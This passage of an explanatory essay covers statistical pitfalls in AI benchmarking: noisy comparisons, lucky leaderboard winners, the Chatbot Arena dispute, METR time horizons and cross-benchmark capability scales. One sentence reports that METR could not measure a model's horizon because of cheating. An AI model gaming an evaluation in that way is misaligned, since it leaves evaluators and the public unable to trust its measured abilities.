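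The mistake is especially easy to make with a series of releases. If each of five releases is 2 points better than the one before, each comparison has only about a one in six chance of being statistically significant. Someone who made these comparisons could report "no significant improvement" most of the time, even though the models gained 10 points in total. Comparing the last release with the original would almost always detect the gain, because 10 points is about five standard errors.

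The leaderboard shows the same pattern. No two neighbouring entries in the top 30 differed significantly, but 194 of the 435 possible pairs did before correction for the number of tests. Liu and colleagues sort the entries into three tiers and warn that entries in the same tier are not necessarily equal.

Supporting a claim of no gain takes an equivalence test. The tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. If the margin is 3 points, the usual version requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −3 and +3. Even if the two models are equally good, it takes about 2,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of passing, assuming one trial per task and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores. Showing that progress has stopped therefore takes at least as many tasks as showing a gain the size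 of the margin.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which looks for changes in models' behaviour, fixes its equivalence bounds in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference. A benchmark tester can run the same comparison with little extra effort. If the procedure often finds a "gain" between two runs of one model, its error bars are too narrow.

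### The winner is usually lucky

The calculations so far assume that the tester chose the two models before seeing any scores. Leaderboards draw attention to the model with the highest score, which reflects luck as well as ability. If ten equally good models with a true success rate of 70% attempt the 500 tasks, and their results correlate at 0.5, the top score will on average be about 2.2 points above 70%. With 100 such models, it will be about 3.6 points above. The top score on a leaderboard can therefore rise by more than a point just because more people submitted entries.

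*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and measuring how far the top model's score on each sample exceeded its score on all the tasks, then scaling the result to the size of the full benchmark. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. The largest excess was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

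On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate for the two tied leaders was 0.9 points, which lowers their score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. None of the 7 was good evidence by itself that the new leader was better than the old one, though some may have been real improvements, and several small rises can add up to a large one.

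Xu and colleagues checked their correction by choosing the winner on a random half of the tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The winner's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. A larger benchmark also helps, but halving the excess in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

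*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some developers had privately tested many variants of a model before releasing one, while the scores of the others stayed hidden. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which could help them tune their models to its voters. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

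They then tried private testing themselves. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A simulation suggested much bigger gains from testing many variants, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

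LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread of ratings the critics had chosen arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, picking the luckiest of 50 variants after 3,000 votes added about 11 points, and the advantage faded as new votes came in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes this luck from the benefit of finding a variant that really is better, which LMArena considers a proper use of a benchmark.

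That distinction is sound, and the operators' criticism of the simulation is convincing. Their answer on the identical copies is weaker. LMArena pointed out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap between their ratings was within the expected noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from that noise. Two intervals can also overlap even when the difference is significant. The intervals for the larger model's two variants overlap, yet the 38-point gap between their ratings is about 2.2 times its standard error, which would count as significant if the pair had not been picked for its gap.

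The programmer Simon Willison objected that the operators' first response did not address the hidden scores, which would have helped the public judge how well each developer was doing. A variant can also be truly better at winning votes on the site without being better at other work, and new votes from the same visitors would not reveal this.

Since May 2025, if a developer has tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena has marked the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. This works well to correct a score inflated by luck, provided that the new votes are judged separately. If they are added to 3,000 old ones, about 60% of the inflation remains.

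### Guarding against selection

The simplest protection against mistaking luck for a better model is to write down, before running the comparison, which models and benchmark it will use, how many trials it will include and how large a gain would matter. If the tester has to pick a winner from many candidates, they should then test the winner on new tasks and report that second score. Rerunning it on the old tasks only partly solves the problem, because this corrects for lucky trials but not for tasks that happened to suit the model.

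Choosing among benchmarks causes the same problem as choosing among models. If a new model is no better than the old one and a developer compares them on 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant gain. A reader who sees only that benchmark has no way to discount the gain. Developers should report every benchmark they ran, including those on which the new model did worse. Singh and colleagues similarly ask Chatbot Arena to publish the scores of all private variants and to limit each developer to about three at a time.

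A report that compares many pairs of models also needs a stricter standard for each pair. Holm's method, a common choice, tests the pair with the smallest p-value against 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, the next against 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a pair fails. In the SWE-bench top 30, Holm's method reduced the number of significant differences from 194 to 41. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and tests it on six models that answered the same 1,497 questions. Claims about the order of the six models held up only when the analysis used both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

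### Choosing tasks as the test goes along

Close comparisons are therefore expensive, but adaptive testing can make rougher ones cheaper. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions and used them to estimate how hard each question was and which abilities it drew on. Their program gives a new model one question at a time. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's abilities and picks the question that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

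After 16 questions, the method could predict a model's scores on 112 other sets of questions with an average error of less than 7 points. Also accounting for the length of questions and answers reduced the tokens needed to reach that accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000. But the error was still between 5 and 6 points after 128 questions. Some of that error is noise in the scores being predicted, which each came from 128 questions, but it is still too large for detecting a 3-point gain. Each model also receives different questions, so the tester loses most of the benefit of pairing. The main analysis left out reasoning models, although a preliminary one suggests that the method works for them too.

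Adaptive testing is therefore better for sorting models into rough groups than for ranking them. A tester with 20 candidates could use it to find the four or five strongest, then run those on the same full set of tasks to rank them.

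## Measuring progress by how long tasks take people

A 5-point gain on a benchmark means little to someone who doesn't know its tasks, and the score can't rise any further once a model solves them all. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Working time is a more familiar unit than benchmark points, and the time horizon has no fixed ceiling.

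### From human times to a model's horizon

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it is √(1 × 4), or two hours. If nobody has tried a task, or nobody has finished it, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.

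METR then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task. A program chooses the h and β that fit the curve to each model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use when written in terms of odds, the number of successes per failure, which equal (h / t)^β.

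Suppose a model has a horizon h of 120 minutes and a β of 0.8. An 8-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, so the odds of success are 0.25^0.8, or 0.33, and the predicted success rate is 25%.

| Time the task takes people | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 21 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 25% |
| 30 hours | 10% |

The tester calculates the horizon for any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80%, this is 120 × 0.25^1.25, or 21 minutes. A model with the same h and a β of 1.6 would have an 80% horizon of 50 minutes, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a good deal in reliability.

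METR's tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. In its calculation, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws new samples of families, of tasks within them and of trials, and fits the curve again each time, so the interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

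### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for a task, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one go what a programmer builds up in stages. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes, and another might run all night without finishing it.

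A tester also cannot make a long task by combining short ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR wants tasks whose steps depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

METR times people who have never seen the task before, so a two-hour task is one that might take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. The tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

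### How changing the tasks changed the trend

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To calculate a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line.

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the task set. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the set to 228 tasks. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of these. METR then measured 14 models again. The table shows some of their 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals.

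| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

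The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so progress looked faster. About 29 months passed between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. On the new tasks, it was 61 times as long, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. METR's own estimate of the doubling time, fitted to the leading models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131.

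New software for running the trials accounted for little of this. When METR ran five models on the original tasks with both the old software and the new, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, but GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. The main cause was the change of tasks, and neither set is clearly more representative of software work in general. The difference between 165 and 131 days is therefore a fair indication of how much a doubling time depends on the choice of tasks, even when many tasks stay the same.

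### Running out of long tasks

To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026 it had few such tasks left. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set contained 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the part of the interval above that comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

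In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The next month, METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating.

Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. She also doubted that the concept would work for much longer tasks. A person debugging a failing test can't usefully hand parts of the job to others, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month-long project into pieces and often finish sooner. If most such projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might also manage projects of almost any size. Its horizon would then rise sharply with little improvement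 in its underlying ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully happen, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

On November 20, 2026, METR published new results with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the rest of the title, measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, so the new result is close to the earlier trend.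 This check is rough because the tasks have changed and the 12-hour figure was itself uncertain.

The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. Paying enough experts to spend a week or more on each task would be slow and expensive, and some of the experts would fail. As tasks get longer, the horizon depends more on how accurate these estimates are.

### Five estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

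In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations and then tested how much its other choices mattered. It had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. Most tasks are much shorter than a strong model's horizon, so flattening its curve makes its estimated 50% horizon longer. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so the estimate gets shorter. The penalty had therefore made progress look slightly too fast. Correcting it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

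The shape of the curve can cause a similar distortion. METR found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, but the standard curve gives such failures almost no probability. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of tasks and the model succeeds on only 90%, the whole curve has to flatten to fit those few failures. To test the effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every trial on tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

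METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the results on that family. The method that predicted best gave all models the same slope, so fitting a separate slope for each model seems to have added more noise than information.

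The choice of tasks mattered even more for Opus 4.6. About 15% of the tasks are public or have public solutions. Leaving these out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them, although the drop would be consistent with contamination. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks that involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 does particularly well. Its success rate on one of them was 100%, up from zero for Opus 4.5. METR concluded that a few tasks can have a large effect on one model's horizon.

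| How METR calculated it | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All these figures fall within the published interval, though the last is at the bottom of it. None of them is the single correct answer, and someone who quotes "12 hours" without the interval is relying on several choices that could reasonably have been made differently. The gap between 7 hours and 12 is smaller than it looks, because at a doubling time of 131 days it amounts to about three months of progress.

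### Errors in the human times

METR's standard calculation treats each task's length as exactly known, but the time people take varies a lot. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length. The geometric mean of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6. Where METR relied on a researcher's estimate, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true length.

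Because of such errors, the longest recorded times will include many that are too high by chance. A strong model that solves some of the tasks with those times will then seem to have a longer horizon than it has. When METR counted every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by 10% to 15%.

In its other check, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to the 7 hours 38 minutes in the table. The size of that reduction is very uncertain, because when METR added about as much error as the times already contain, the horizon increased by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

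If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long. On a logarithmic scale, this systematic error would move all the points up by the same amount, so the slope of the line, and therefore the doubling time, would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis published in late November, supports this reasoning. Carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

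ErnestScribbler also tried counting the human attempts that failed. METR's standard method leaves them out, which makes a hard task look shorter than it is if the people who gave up would have taken the longest. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's adjustment for random error lowered Opus 4.6's horizon, so corrections can move the published figures in either direction.

The doubling time would change if the error grew with the length of the task. Suppose the recorded lengths are right for one-minute tasks but become steadily more exaggerated for longer ones, until a task recorded as 16 hours really takes 8. There are 9.9 doublings between one minute and 16 hours but only 8.9 between one minute and 8 hours, so a measured doubling time of 131 days should be 146. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data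 can't rule out. Those tasks would then look too short, and true progress would be faster than the measured trend. Because the lengths of most of the newest and longest tasks are estimates, METR could reduce this uncertainty by timing several people on even a small random sample of them.

### Is every doubling the same size?

On METR's chart, an increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests whether the two increases require a similar improvement in the model.

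Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory, a method that designers of school exams use to separate the difficulty of questions from the ability of pupils. It gives every task a difficulty and every model an ability, and the gap between the two determines the probability that the model succeeds at the task. If both strong and weak models mostly fail a task, its estimated difficulty is high. They estimated the difficulties from the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They then fitted a flexible curve to the relationship between a task's difficulty and how long it takes people, whereas METR's formula assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

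Difficulty for the models rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needed only a small improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, and a much larger one to raise it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To check their curve, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to four fifths of the task families at a time and predicted the results on the rest. Their predictions scored better on all 12 measures than those from a version of METR's formula with one slope for all models. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The two methods gave nearly the same curves for the strongest models, so the flat stretch is not a reason to doubt the horizons of recent models.

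The estimated abilities measure progress more directly, because they don't have to be converted into human task times. After Nguyen and Fithian rescaled them, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from the improved curve did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how able the models are at this set of tasks, even where its times are inaccurate. A reader can trust its steady rise and still doubt that a particular model in 2023 had a horizon of exactly four minutes.

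There could also be flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, where METR's older tasks ended. Cotra's suggestion that month-long projects divide into shorter tasks implies a flat one, which would make horizons rise faster even if the models' ability did not improve any faster. A tester who adds much longer tasks should therefore plot their estimated difficulty against human time before interpreting the new doubling time. The plot also shows whether human time predicts difficulty at all. It does for METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak relationship for tasks that involve understanding videos.

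Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated trials on the same task are less informative than they look. Under METR's formula, independent trials would all give the same result for about 60% of model-task pairs, but the actual trials did so for 83%.

### Other reliability levels and other curves

METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model's 80% horizon depends on its results at every task length. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warns that better performance on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon, even though this horizon sounds more useful than the 50% one to someone who has to rely on the result. For example, if the model with an h of 120 minutes and a β of 0.8 gets better at 8-hour tasks, the program might now fit an h of 150 minutes and a β of 0.6. The model's 80% horizon would then fall from 21 minutes to 15, although it has not got worse at any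 task.

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the 80% horizon more than the easy ones raise it. The effect is real, but METR fits its curve to the results on easy and hard tasks together, so the published figures should already include much of it. METR also tried smoothing the observed success rates without assuming a particular curve. This put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at a little over an hour, within a few minutes of the standard result, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold error. Moss and METR agree that such modeling choices mainly change the level of the horizons, and Moss finds that this one would shift forecasts by no more than about a year.

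Measuring a 99% horizon would be even harder. It would require many more tasks, they would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

The formula also describes the results without explaining them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compares it with a different curve, in which each extra minute of human time reduces the chance of success by the same proportion. The two curves gave similar horizons and much the same ranking of models, but their predictions can differ for tasks far from the horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours, the second curve predicts 6% success on an 8-hour task (0.5⁴), while METR's formula with a β of 0.8 predicts 25%. A fitted curve is therefore safest for estimating the 50% horizon. For 8-hour tasks, the model's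 actual success rate on tasks of roughly that length is better evidence than the curve.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing the fixed success rate with human reliability, because people fail long tasks too. It defines a horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human participants. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

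The difference does not mean that METR missed most of the progress, because the same improvement can change the two horizons by different amounts. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.4, while a model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.8. Their curves cross at 30 minutes, and the model is more reliable than people on shorter tasks. If the model's 50% horizon doubles to 4 hours with the same slope, the curves cross at 2 hours, so the crossing point has quadrupled. The closer the two slopes are, the faster the crossing point moves, and a small error in either slope can move it a long way. The comparison with people is useful for deciding whether to give a model a particular kind of task, but it is a poor way to measure the speed of progress.

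### Which conclusions hold up

The strongest conclusion is that the length of software task that leading models can do has grown very quickly, and no plausible correction would make that growth slow. In version 1.1, the first GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Opus 4.6 appeared 35 months later, and its published horizon of 12 hours implies a doubling every 4.5 months. If we use the lowest figure in the table above, 5 hours 20 minutes, for Opus 4.6 and keep GPT-4's horizon the same, the doubling time is still 5.3 months.

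Whether progress has sped up is less certain. On the version 1.1 tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The shorter period contains fewer models, and those models are closest to the limit of the task set, where the horizons are least reliable. The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) reported in November fits a trend that is faster than the original seven months but does not keep accelerating.

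A single horizon is best read as a rough length of time, such as "several hours" or "about a working week". A 10% or 20% difference between two models' horizons isn't enough to rank them. That requires a paired comparison of their results on each task.

Anyone who builds a similar measure for another field should time several people on each task where possible, record their failures as well as their successes, and say which times are estimates. It would also help to fit one slope for all the models as a check on the usual method, and to publish the raw success rates for each range of task lengths.

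## Joining benchmarks into a long series and reading its trend

Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a long trend. When Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and had solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated.

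A chart of this benchmark would show a rise of more than 90 percentage points in 14 months and then an almost flat line, because later models can gain at most 2.4 points. Tracking progress for longer requires moving to harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the old ones, and working out how scores on different benchmarks compare.

### When a benchmark stops separating models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they took the gap between the best score and the fifth best and divided it by the gap's standard error. If the result is g, their saturation index is

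S = exp(−g²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more "high saturation", and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. Fourteen of those were at 0.9 or above.

The number 29 depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error, which counts a benchmark of n tasks as only √n tasks so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 400 tasks and the fifth best scores 86%. Counting the benchmark as 20 tasks gives the gap a standard error of 10.3 points, so g is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which is high. Counting all 400 tasks would give a standard error of 2.3 points and an index of 0.05, which is low.

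When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index using the full number of tasks, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category (out of five), but their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. Using the full number of tasks can only lower the index, so fewer benchmarks would count as saturated.

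The formula also affects one of the study's main findings, that larger benchmarks are less saturated. With the same top scores, a benchmark of 1,600 tasks would have an index of 0.74 instead of 0.86, only because its standard error is smaller. Age was the other consistent predictor of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those up to two years old to 54.5% among those over five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own.

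Models can get a high index without mastering the tasks. Five models that all score 12% would get an index of 1. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it. Before retiring a benchmark, a tester should check whether the top scores are near the ceiling and whether finer scoring than pass/fail would show differences between the models.

The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and it advises against relying on private test sets alone. But it compared very few private benchmarks, with 4 in one version of the paper and 8 in another. If half of them were saturated, the 95% interval for the true share would be 15% to 85% with 4 benchmarks and 22% to 78% with 8. Even if keeping tasks private halved the share of benchmarks that saturate, a comparison this small would probably miss the effect. Privacy only guards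 against contamination, though, so a private benchmark can still saturate as models get better at its tasks.

### Putting separate benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI joins benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale for models and benchmarks. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how fast scores rise as models improve.

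In an example from Epoch AI, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so 13 points are enough. ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its difficulty, but models pass through its useful range sooner. A steep slope usually means that a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard.

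Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so a program estimates them together by searching for values that bring the predicted scores close to the real ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, stresses that the calculation uses no release dates or information about computing power. If newer models rank higher, this is because of their scores, not because progress was built into the formula.

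A small example shows how the method compares two models that have no benchmark in common:

| Model | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 80% | 20% |
| New | not tested | 50% |

Suppose both benchmarks have a slope α of 0.1. Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α, so a model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. Old's capability equals X's difficulty, and New's equals Y's. Middle scored 80% on X and 20% on Y, so its capability is ln(4) / 0.1, or about 13.9 points, above X's difficulty and the same amount below Y's. New is therefore 27.7 points ahead of Old, although each scored 50% on the benchmark it took.

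This comparison is less certain than a direct one because it depends on four scores instead of two. If each benchmark has 100 independent tasks, New's lead has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The middle model could also bias the comparison. If its developer had trained it specially for tasks like those in Y, it might have scored 35% there, and New's lead would have appeared to be only 20 points. A tester should therefore link two benchmarks with several models, preferably from different developers.

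With real data, the slopes are unknown too. Comparing the slopes of two benchmarks requires at least two models of different ability that have been run on both. If nobody runs old models on a new benchmark, or new models on an old one, the two benchmarks have no models in common and any joint scale is guesswork. The best time to run the same models on both is while each benchmark still separates stronger models from weaker ones.

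Scores near 0% or 100% work poorly for linking benchmarks. On a 100-task benchmark with a slope of 0.1, one more correct answer raises a model's ECI by 0.4 points when its score is around 50%, but by 7 points when it goes from 98% to 99%. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores, adjusted to a common range, lie between 10% and 90%.

### What the numbers on the scale mean

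Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the formula's predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water to fix his thermometer's scale.

A gain of 10 points is therefore half the distance between those two models. Zero on this scale has no special meaning, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable. The ratio between two rates of progress is meaningful, because it would be the same with any other anchors. The anchor models have no error bars, and the 90% interval around any other model's score shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

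Epoch AI recalculates the ECI as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. All the values in a trend should come from the same calculation, because combining a score published last year with one published today could show a rise or fall that comes only from the recalculation.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a different scale, on which GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. It found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. That is very roughly 13 to 16 ECI points a year, depending on which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor.

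### Missing scores and more than one ability

That paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802, so about four fifths of the scores were missing. The gaps do little harm if they are unrelated to how well a model would have done. But developers decide which results to publish, and a developer that leaves out weak results will make its model look more capable than it is. Many of the published scores also come from different harnesses.

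The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate when almost every model scores near zero, because the data can't show whether the tasks are slightly or far beyond current models. The paper estimated that the hardest benchmarks of 2025 were well beyond the best models, but warned that these estimates were probably too high. FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the hardest, lasted less than a year after that.

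A more basic objection is that capability isn't one thing, since a model can be better than another at coding and worse at interpreting pictures. The paper found signs of this in its prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper also cites an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found two main patterns in benchmark scores. One was general ability, and the other, which Burnham named "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

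A tester can extend the formula to allow for this. Each model could have four capabilities instead of one, for example in coding, mathematics, vision and general knowledge, and each benchmark would have a slope for each capability. This requires far more data. Four scores would be just enough to estimate a model's four capabilities, with none left over to check the result. Krumdick and colleagues, whose adaptive test estimates several capabilities at once, had their models' answers to more than 100,000 individual questions.

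One number is still a good summary for many purposes. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. It also predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks (R² = 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks that had enough data).

The trend depends on the mix of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it about twice as much influence, even though the questions are the same. If most of the benchmarks test coding, a developer that shifts its effort from vision to coding will seem to make faster progress overall. To see how much the mix matters, a tester can leave out one field at a time and recalculate the trend.

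### Why percentage points mislead

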